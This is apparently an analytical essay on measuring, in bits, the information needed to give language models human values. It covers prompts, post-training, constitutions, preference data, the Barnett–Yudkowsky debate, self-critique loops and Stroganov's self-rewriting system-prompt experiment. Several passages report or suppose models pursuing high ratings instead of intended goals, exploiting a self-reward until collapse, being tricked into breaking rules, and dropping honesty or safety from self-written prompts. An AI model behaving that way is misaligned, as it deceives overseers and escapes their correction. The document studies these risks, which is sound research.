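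Vergara-Browne and colleagues' figures also exclude the search for the programs, which used training data and many different settings. This is legitimate for an upper bound on description length, because a program's length doesn't depend on how hard it was to find. But there are 2^4,358 strings of 4,358 bits, and the researchers needed examples of correct answers to pick out a good one. People who disagree about values would disagree about which examples to use. So even if a half-kilobyte program would make a model's verdicts almost always right, we might not recognise it.

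### What post-training changes

After pre-training, developers usually post-train a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models at three stages: with random weights, after pre-training and after post-training.

Pre-training made high scores possible. The best program found for the smaller Olmo3 solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. But reaching the best score could take a very long program, about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) for the pre-trained Olmo3 and 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes) for SmolLM3.

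After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made hardly any difference. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take the drop in program length as evidence that post-training makes abilities from pre-training much easier to reach.

Part of the fall is a matter of accounting. Post-training changes the weights, and the calculation treats the weights as free. Whatever information the developers added has moved from the program into the model, as in the language where a single bit stands for the whole target. For any task T,

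K(T | pre-trained) ≤ K(post-trained | pre-trained) + K(T | post-trained) + constant.

We can therefore infer little from a small final term about how much the developers put in. Here the developers had included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the result. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran further tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

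The same reasoning applies to an assistant that behaves well when given a one-line instruction. The user may add only that line, but the developers may already have added a great many judgements about good behaviour.

### What a prompt contributes

The value that Pass assigns to a hint or any other prompt is simple to calculate for a model that answers immediately. If P(z) is the probability that the model gives answer z without the prompt, and P(z | p) is the probability with it, the prompt is worth

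log₂ [P(z | p) / P(z)] bits.

A prompt that raises the probability of an answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4 therefore provides about 8 bits of information. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this number is easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a model can sometimes make up for the lack of a hint by reasoning for longer. Pass therefore adds a term for the logarithm of the amount of reasoning. Suppose that a model needs 100 tokens of reasoning to have a 1 in 2 chance of giving the answer with a hint, and 6,400 tokens to have a 1 in 8 chance without it. The hint is then worth 8 bits, 6 for the saving in tokens and 2 for the higher probability. This matches the fall in the expected number of tokens needed to get the answer by repeated attempts, from 51,200 to 200,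 a factor of 2^8.

Pass uses the median over many attempts because reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. A mean could depend too heavily on the one attempt in a billion that happens to find the decisive idea.

Once someone has specified which verdicts to look for, the measure could show how much a set of moral principles changes a model's verdicts, but it can't show whether the specified verdicts are right. A prompt that makes a model recommend cruelty could score the same number of bits as one that makes it recommend kindness.

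### Preferences and constitutions in kilobytes

Developers often give a model information about values by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million choices carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. (This leaves out the answers themselves, which add information if people wrote them.)

The useful amount is usually smaller. Suppose each choice matches the judgement a person would make on careful reflection only 75% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be better. By Shannon's measure, each choice then carries about 0.19 bits of information about that judgement, and a million choices carry about 24 kilobytes. The choices add even less if the model could already predict many of them.

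Some developers also write down principles for a model in a document called a constitution. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has more than 20,000 words. At six characters a word and one bit a character, a constitution of 25,000 words carries about 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes.

| Information added to a model | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Program that raised Olmo3 to 72.2% in mathematics | 0.5 kilobytes |
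| Constitution of 25,000 words | 19 kilobytes |
| One million pairwise preferences | At most 125 kilobytes |
| Program that raised Olmo3 to 78.4% in mathematics | 151 kilobytes |
| Program at which SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off | 6 gigabytes |

These sizes are tiny compared with the model, but this doesn't show that they are large enough. A constitution can be short because it relies on the model to interpret words such as "honest" and "harm". If the model's concept of harm differs from ours, the document may not contain enough information to correct it. A million preferences also fall well short of the 4 million bits that a safe objective needs in one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, though pre-training text also conveys people's preferences and would count towards that total.

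### Whether models already specify human values

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) claims that language models have made it much easier to specify human values than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. A genie that only had to increase her distance from the building's centre might throw her out of a window. You also want her unhurt, along with many other things you would never think to mention.

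Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did not make this kind of mistake. It generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He accepts that MIRI never thought advanced AI would fail to understand people. His claim is about the separate problem of obtaining a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, but people can ask GPT-4 a question and read its answer.

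This would make the description length K(target | model) very small. A commenter on the essay summarised the proposal as code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, and Barnett thought this was reasonably accurate. The code would take perhaps a few hundred bits.

Whether a trained model would output the target depends on what the target is. Barnett has in mind the judgements of ordinary people, and he expected models to match those about as well as another person could. He points out that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes its subject as the judgements "you would make". But if the target is what people would value after long reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition, even a model that reproduces ordinary judgement perfectly may not be good enough. Barnett considers this an unreasonably high standard for avoiding catastrophe. Some of his critics reply that a system much more powerful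 than any human needs better judgement than humans have.

### Whether human concepts are natural ones

A short instruction to a model works only if the model's concepts match the ones people have in mind. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect they often will. He thinks the world makes only a limited set of concepts useful, which he calls natural abstractions, and that very different minds would choose from the same set.

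Wentworth's usual example is a tree. An alien that didn't care about anything on Earth's surface might have no concept of a tree, just like one that had never seen the Earth. Values therefore affect which concepts a mind uses. But Wentworth expects that a mind will either have the concept of a tree or lack it, with no continuous range of slightly different concepts in between. If he is right, people could identify a concept precisely without first fully describing human values.

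The number of bits saved could be large. If a mind can choose from a million natural concepts, picking out one takes about 20 bits, and picking out one for each of the eighteen entries on Frankena's list takes about 360. The weights for balancing them would take more. If concepts varied continuously, each would also need further bits to fix its exact boundary.

One critic expects concepts to vary continuously between minds. If a program has to reproduce a photograph of a dog with only 100 colours, the best colours change slightly when the dog moves or when the program measures errors differently. Concepts might similarly shift with a mind's values and senses. Wentworth replied that such shifts would be slight. Programs that sort the same scattered points into groups might draw the edges a little differently, but they would find six groups, or three, or two, not something halfway between six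 and one.

This account is plausible for trees, but consent and dignity may not form equally distinct groups. Training still strongly favours learning such concepts, because a language model can't predict human writing well without them. But slight differences between the model's concepts and ours could matter if a powerful agent searched for outcomes near the edge of a concept. Someone who asks for happy people might get beings that fall just inside the model's concept of a person and just outside ours.

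### Containing values and being governed by them

Yudkowsky's main reply to Barnett was that an AI can contain information about values without that information controlling what it does. He had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He thought complexity mattered because engineers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, and getting anything into them is already difficult and unreliable. He compared better predictions of human judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might be useful parts but don't solve the main problem.

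Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, agreed that the main problem is how to aim a very capable system at any chosen goal. He considered choosing the right goal a smaller but nontrivial problem, and asked how, specifically, good language understanding would make the main problem easier. Another reply in the discussion of Barnett's essay was that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a very short program, and that nobody thinks it makes superintelligence safe.

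Defenders of Barnett found the comparison with a telephone call unfair. They argued that a person on the telephone would be slower than the AI and would lack most of the information relevant to its decision, while a language model could be part of the AI itself and use the same knowledge of the world. On this view, designers once expected to build a reasoning machine first and find a way to describe human values to it later, but can now begin with parts that already represent those values. One defender admitted that pointing a system at these representations was still hard to do well.

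Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He thought MIRI's older arguments treated specifying values and making an AI pursue them as separate problems. If so, solving one is progress even if the other remains, as it would for an AI that had learned about ethics but pursued only making paperclips.

Another objection is that K(target | model) may be the wrong quantity to look at, even if it is small. Developers adjust a neural network's weights until it performs well in training, rather than writing a goal into it. If several goals would produce the same performance, the network may end up with whichever is easiest to represent. In that case, the important comparison is between the length of the intended goal, given the model's knowledge, and the lengths of the alternatives.

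Suppose that "do what is good for people" takes 200 bits to specify given the model, and "do what gets a high rating" takes 50. If training favours goals in proportion to 2^(−length), the rating goal is 2^150 times more likely. A better model might shorten the two descriptions to 100 bits and 20, but the rating goal would still be 2^80 times more likely. The example exaggerates how closely training follows description length, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. But it does show that better knowledge of human values need not make a system more likely to pursue them.

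Critics of Yudkowsky asked how anyone could tell that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. If training reliably changes a model's behaviour, that seems to be some evidence about what controls the behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further than in his essay. He argues that a model could understand morality without caring about it, but that this isn't the most plausible explanation of good behaviour. He thinks it more likely that good behaviour generalises from training to new situations, like many other things that models learn.

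Behaviour is awkward evidence of a model's values because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, different values can fit the same policy. A model that answers every test question well might value what people value, or it might value high ratings and plan sensibly to get them. Tests in new situations can rule out some possibilities. Engineers can also examine a model's internal workings much more easily than a brain's, although they don't yet understand most of what they find.

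One participant who sided with MIRI was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but thought the question was whether this would survive strong pressure. He suggested testing whether developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, without separate filters to block bad requests and answers. If they could, he would become more optimistic. When a model can explain a rule correctly but breaks it after a cleverly worded request, it contains the information about the rule, but something else determines what it does in that conversation.

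Barnett hopes that, as systems become more capable, judging an action will usually be easier than thinking of it. People could then notice when a slightly smarter AI behaves badly and correct it during training. They could keep adding bits this way as systems improve, provided they can recognise the bad actions.

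## What self-critique and self-training can add

People can correct an AI only when they recognise its mistakes, so developers also have language models correct themselves. A model can criticise its own answer and write a better one, and further training can then teach it to give the better answer straight away. This is a practical example of reflection, and it is easier to study than human reflection because researchers can list what went into it and restart the same model from the same state repeatedly.

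### The steps of a self-critique loop

The best-known loop of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developers write a list of principles. Suppose a user then asks how to read his partner's private messages, and the model's draft explains how. A program prompts the model to critique the draft using one of the principles, and the model writes that the answer would help someone invade another person's privacy. The program then prompts it for a revision, which declines to explain the method and suggests that he talk to his partner. The developers collect revisions for many such requests and train the model to give the revised answers straight away. In a further stage, the model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace people's ratings of which answer is less harmful. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov,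 2026) classes the method as self-improvement because the model evaluates itself.

We can trace where the information comes from, as with coherent extrapolated volition:

K(new model) ≤ K(starting model) + K(principles) + K(requests and instructions) + K(selection and training rules) + K(random choices) + constant.

The starting model supplies whatever it learned from its pre-training data and from any earlier human ratings. The critiques and revisions don't need to be counted separately, because they follow from the other inputs. By Pass's measure, a critique that makes the revised answer much more likely is still worth many bits, but because the model wrote the critique itself, those bits measure a saving in computation.

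Whether selection can add outside information depends on who selects. Suppose a model writes 50 drafts for each of 10,000 requests, and a person picks the best draft each time. Each choice carries up to 5.6 bits, so the person could add up to about 56,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. If the model picks instead, its choices follow from its weights and the selection rule, so they add no further information.

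Some later methods use no written principles. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several answers and scores them by its own judgement. The scores guide its training, and the new model does the scoring in the next round. Other methods reward whichever answer the model gives most often, or look for answers that fit together well across many questions. The result depends more on the starting model when the designers write down less.

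### Sharpening

Such a loop can improve a model even though it adds so little information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that a model may contain good answers that it rarely produces. A model is often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, so it can use its own judgement to find these answers and then learn to give them first. They call this sharpening.

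In their simplest version, the model scores an answer by how probable it finds that answer:

score(y) = log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. Calculating this for one answer is easy. Finding the answer with the highest score can be extremely hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

Suppose a model's most probable answer to a question has a probability of 1%, and thousands of less probable answers share the other 99%. A single sample will almost certainly be one of the others. But if a program draws 300 answers, there is a 95% chance that the most probable one is among them, and the program can identify it by comparing scores. Training on that answer then makes it the model's usual response.

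The number of draws needed depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, the average over requests of 1/π(most probable answer|x), which is 100 in the example. They prove that, for any method that only draws answers and calculates their probabilities, the number of draws needed in the worst case grows almost in proportion to coverage. If the answer has a probability of one in a billion, sampling will hardly ever find it. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this limit.

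Huang and colleagues also tested the idea with seven models on six tasks. Picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat the standard method, which builds a single answer by choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved them.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the same explanation. It describes the gains as computational, because sharpening makes near-optimal answers easier to sample. It cites a sampling method by Karan and Du that rivals strong reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks without further training. If better sampling does about as well as training, the original model must already have had much of the ability.

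Sharpening improves a model only if its high-scoring answers are also good. That is plausible for school mathematics, where errors vary and the correct solution keeps recurring. But on a moral question, the most probable answer may just be the most common opinion in the training text.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judgement could improve its answers. They drew 128 answers to each question, had the same model grade them, and discarded those with low grades. The generation-verification gap is

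gap = average accuracy of the answers kept − average accuracy of all the answers.

If 50% of all the answers are right and 60% of the kept answers are right, the gap is ten percentage points. A gap of zero means the model's grades don't help in choosing between its answers.

The size of the gap depended on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, a 72-billion-parameter model answered about 41% correctly, but the gap was below one point. A model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering by its own grades raised the same model's success rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on the puzzles, although checking a completed grid takes only a few simple rules. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no useful gap. With some grading methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing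 power used in pre-training. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the differences between tasks may well persist.

Self-critique can help a lot with rules that are easy to check once an answer is written. For example, a model that would reveal someone's address without thinking can easily check its draft for one. But if a model has never learned that some practice is cruel, asking it to grade its own answers probably won't teach it that.

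Song and colleagues also let one model grade another's answers. The gap shrank as the answering model became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to detect. A weaker grader did not always help. This is some evidence against Barnett's hope that people will be able to judge the actions of slightly smarter systems, although the graders were language models and the tasks were mathematical.

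### Amplifying mistakes

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models of several sizes. The models became more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise some rare correct answers and may have settled on wrong ones.

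Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each round of training teaches it the majority verdict among 101 of its own answers. The majority is right about 98% of the time on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time on one it gets right 40% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model's accuracy stays at 50%, but the chance that two of its answers to the same question agree rises from 52% to about 96%. An observer who saw only the growing consistency might mistake it for moral progress.

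*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a 2025 study of training with majority votes. The model's performance and the quality of its votes improved at first, but with prolonged training the model learned to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* claims a mathematical guarantee of stable progress for self-rewarding training. The guarantee depends on a quantity that reflects the model's internal consistency and stability, but a model can be consistent and stable and still be wrong.

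*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training successive models on their predecessors' output reduces the entropy of the training data, and would do so even if the models understood themselves perfectly. In the case of values, rare views would presumably disappear first, and some of those may be right.

### Answers that fit together

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains several self-improvement methods as a search for answers that fit together. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole set. The negative of this logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model.

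In their example, a person chooses sauces for burgers and for fries. Considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But everyone who chooses mayonnaise for one chooses it for the other. Mayonnaise on both therefore has a probability of 30% and takes 1.7 bits to describe. Mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 17.5% and takes 2.5 bits, so a search for coherence picks mayonnaise for both.

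Qiu and colleagues connect this search with reflective equilibrium and prove a lower bound on its accuracy when people also supply some correct answers. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the full set of correct answers given the model, which is much like K(target | model) with the model's own predictions as the code. Suppose the correct verdicts on a vast number of moral questions take 1,000 bits to describe, and people give correct verdicts on a random sample of those questions. With 95% confidence, a method that balances agreement with the sample against coherence will then get at least 80% of all the questions right if the sample contains 100,000 verdicts, and at least 94% if it contains a million. If the correct verdicts take 10,000 bits, a sample of 100,000 guarantees only 37%. The actual accuracy could be much higher than these minimums.

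Without verdicts from people, the search returns whatever answers the model rates as most coherent. Qiu and colleagues conclude that any improvement then comes from information already in the pre-trained model. A model trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society might rate a defence of slavery as more coherent than its rejection. Qiu and colleagues also found that pushing too hard for coherence could make the search settle on a narrow set of answers before exploring enough alternatives.

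### Why mathematics has a checker and ethics does not

A proof checker avoids this dependence on the model's own ratings. It is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a model writes 64 attempted proofs and exactly one is valid, the checker can identify it even if the model rated another attempt higher. Identifying one attempt out of 64 takes six bits of information.

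The checker is a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure it adds little information, however many proofs it checks. A model with limited computing time can still learn from the checker's results, as AlphaZero learned from its games. Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity is meant to measure this kind of learning. The results also don't depend on the model's beliefs, and mathematicians agree on the rules the checker applies.

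An equivalent checker for values would take a proposed action and output whether it was right. But such a program would itself be a value specification, so developers who had one could use it to train a model without needing the model's reflection to discover the target values.

Several methods can partly check a model's verdicts. A program can detect contradictions between them, but many incompatible sets of values are each internally consistent. Observation can correct factual mistakes, such as a false belief about which drug helps a patient. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes that models balance their principles and moral judgements against background theories from fields such as psychology, whose evidence should be largely independent of those judgements. This could bring in outside information, but someone still has to decide which facts matter morally. People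 can also rate the verdicts, though they often disagree, and their ratings can contain the same mistakes as the text the model learned from.

### Models that rewrite their own principles

Constitutional AI revises answers while its principles stay fixed. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) points out that reflective equilibrium differs from ordinary optimisation because it revises principles and judgements together. Stroganov's experiment is closer to reflective equilibrium, because he let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation.

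Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change would help. One version of the task set no goal, a second asked the model to make itself happier, and a third asked it to make itself better by its own definition. Stroganov ran every model three times on each version, for 54 runs in total, usually with a limit of 20 rounds.

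To check whether the revisions in the self-improvement runs were real improvements, he had the models answer test questions under the old and new prompts. The model using the old prompt then judged which answer was better, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
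|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, stopped in 2 of 9 runs, but was no longer available for the comparison.) In 42 of the 76 comparisons, the verdict depended on which answer came first. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it never stopped. The model described one revision as a remarkable evolution, although it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels. None of the models' 631 notes on their revisions mentioned the possibility that a difference between two versions was due to chance.

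Whether some models stopped depended heavily on the wording of the task. GPT-5.1 stopped in all three runs that had no goal but in none of the runs about happiness. Grok-4 stopped in every run of both kinds but never when the task was to improve itself.

Separate runs of the same model agreed only partly. For each pair of final prompts, Stroganov divided the number of values named in both by the number named in either. Two prompts that each name four values and share three would score 3/5, or 0.6. The average score was 0.59 for prompts from the same model and 0.48 for prompts from different models. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first draft. But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from the prompt.

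Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. For each model, the final prompts were closer to its own initial answers than to any other model's. We would expect this if reflection mostly passes on what the starting point contains. However, he measured which values the prompts mention, not how the models behave, and two prompts that both mention honesty may lead to different choices when honesty hurts someone.

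### Counting a model's end points

Stroganov's runs varied the task and left the rest to chance, so they can't show whether the order of considerations affects which views a model settles on. To test this, researchers could give one model the same 100 moral cases and ten principles in 1,000 random orders. In each run, the model would revise its principles and verdicts until it stopped making changes. It would then answer 200 new moral questions, and the researchers would group the runs by their answers.

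If all the runs gave nearly the same answers, order would contribute almost no information. If they fell into eight equally common groups, it would contribute three bits, like the order in which Ann considered her six principles. The researchers would also need to run a single order many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If repeated runs in one order disagreed on 5% of the questions and runs in different orders disagreed on 20%, most of the variation would come from order. Rewording the cases while keeping their order fixed would measure the effect of wording in the same way.

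If only one order in 1,000 led to a particular end point, 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of missing it. The researchers should also record the model's answers before it reflects, because a model that repeated its initial opinions would reach the same end point every time.
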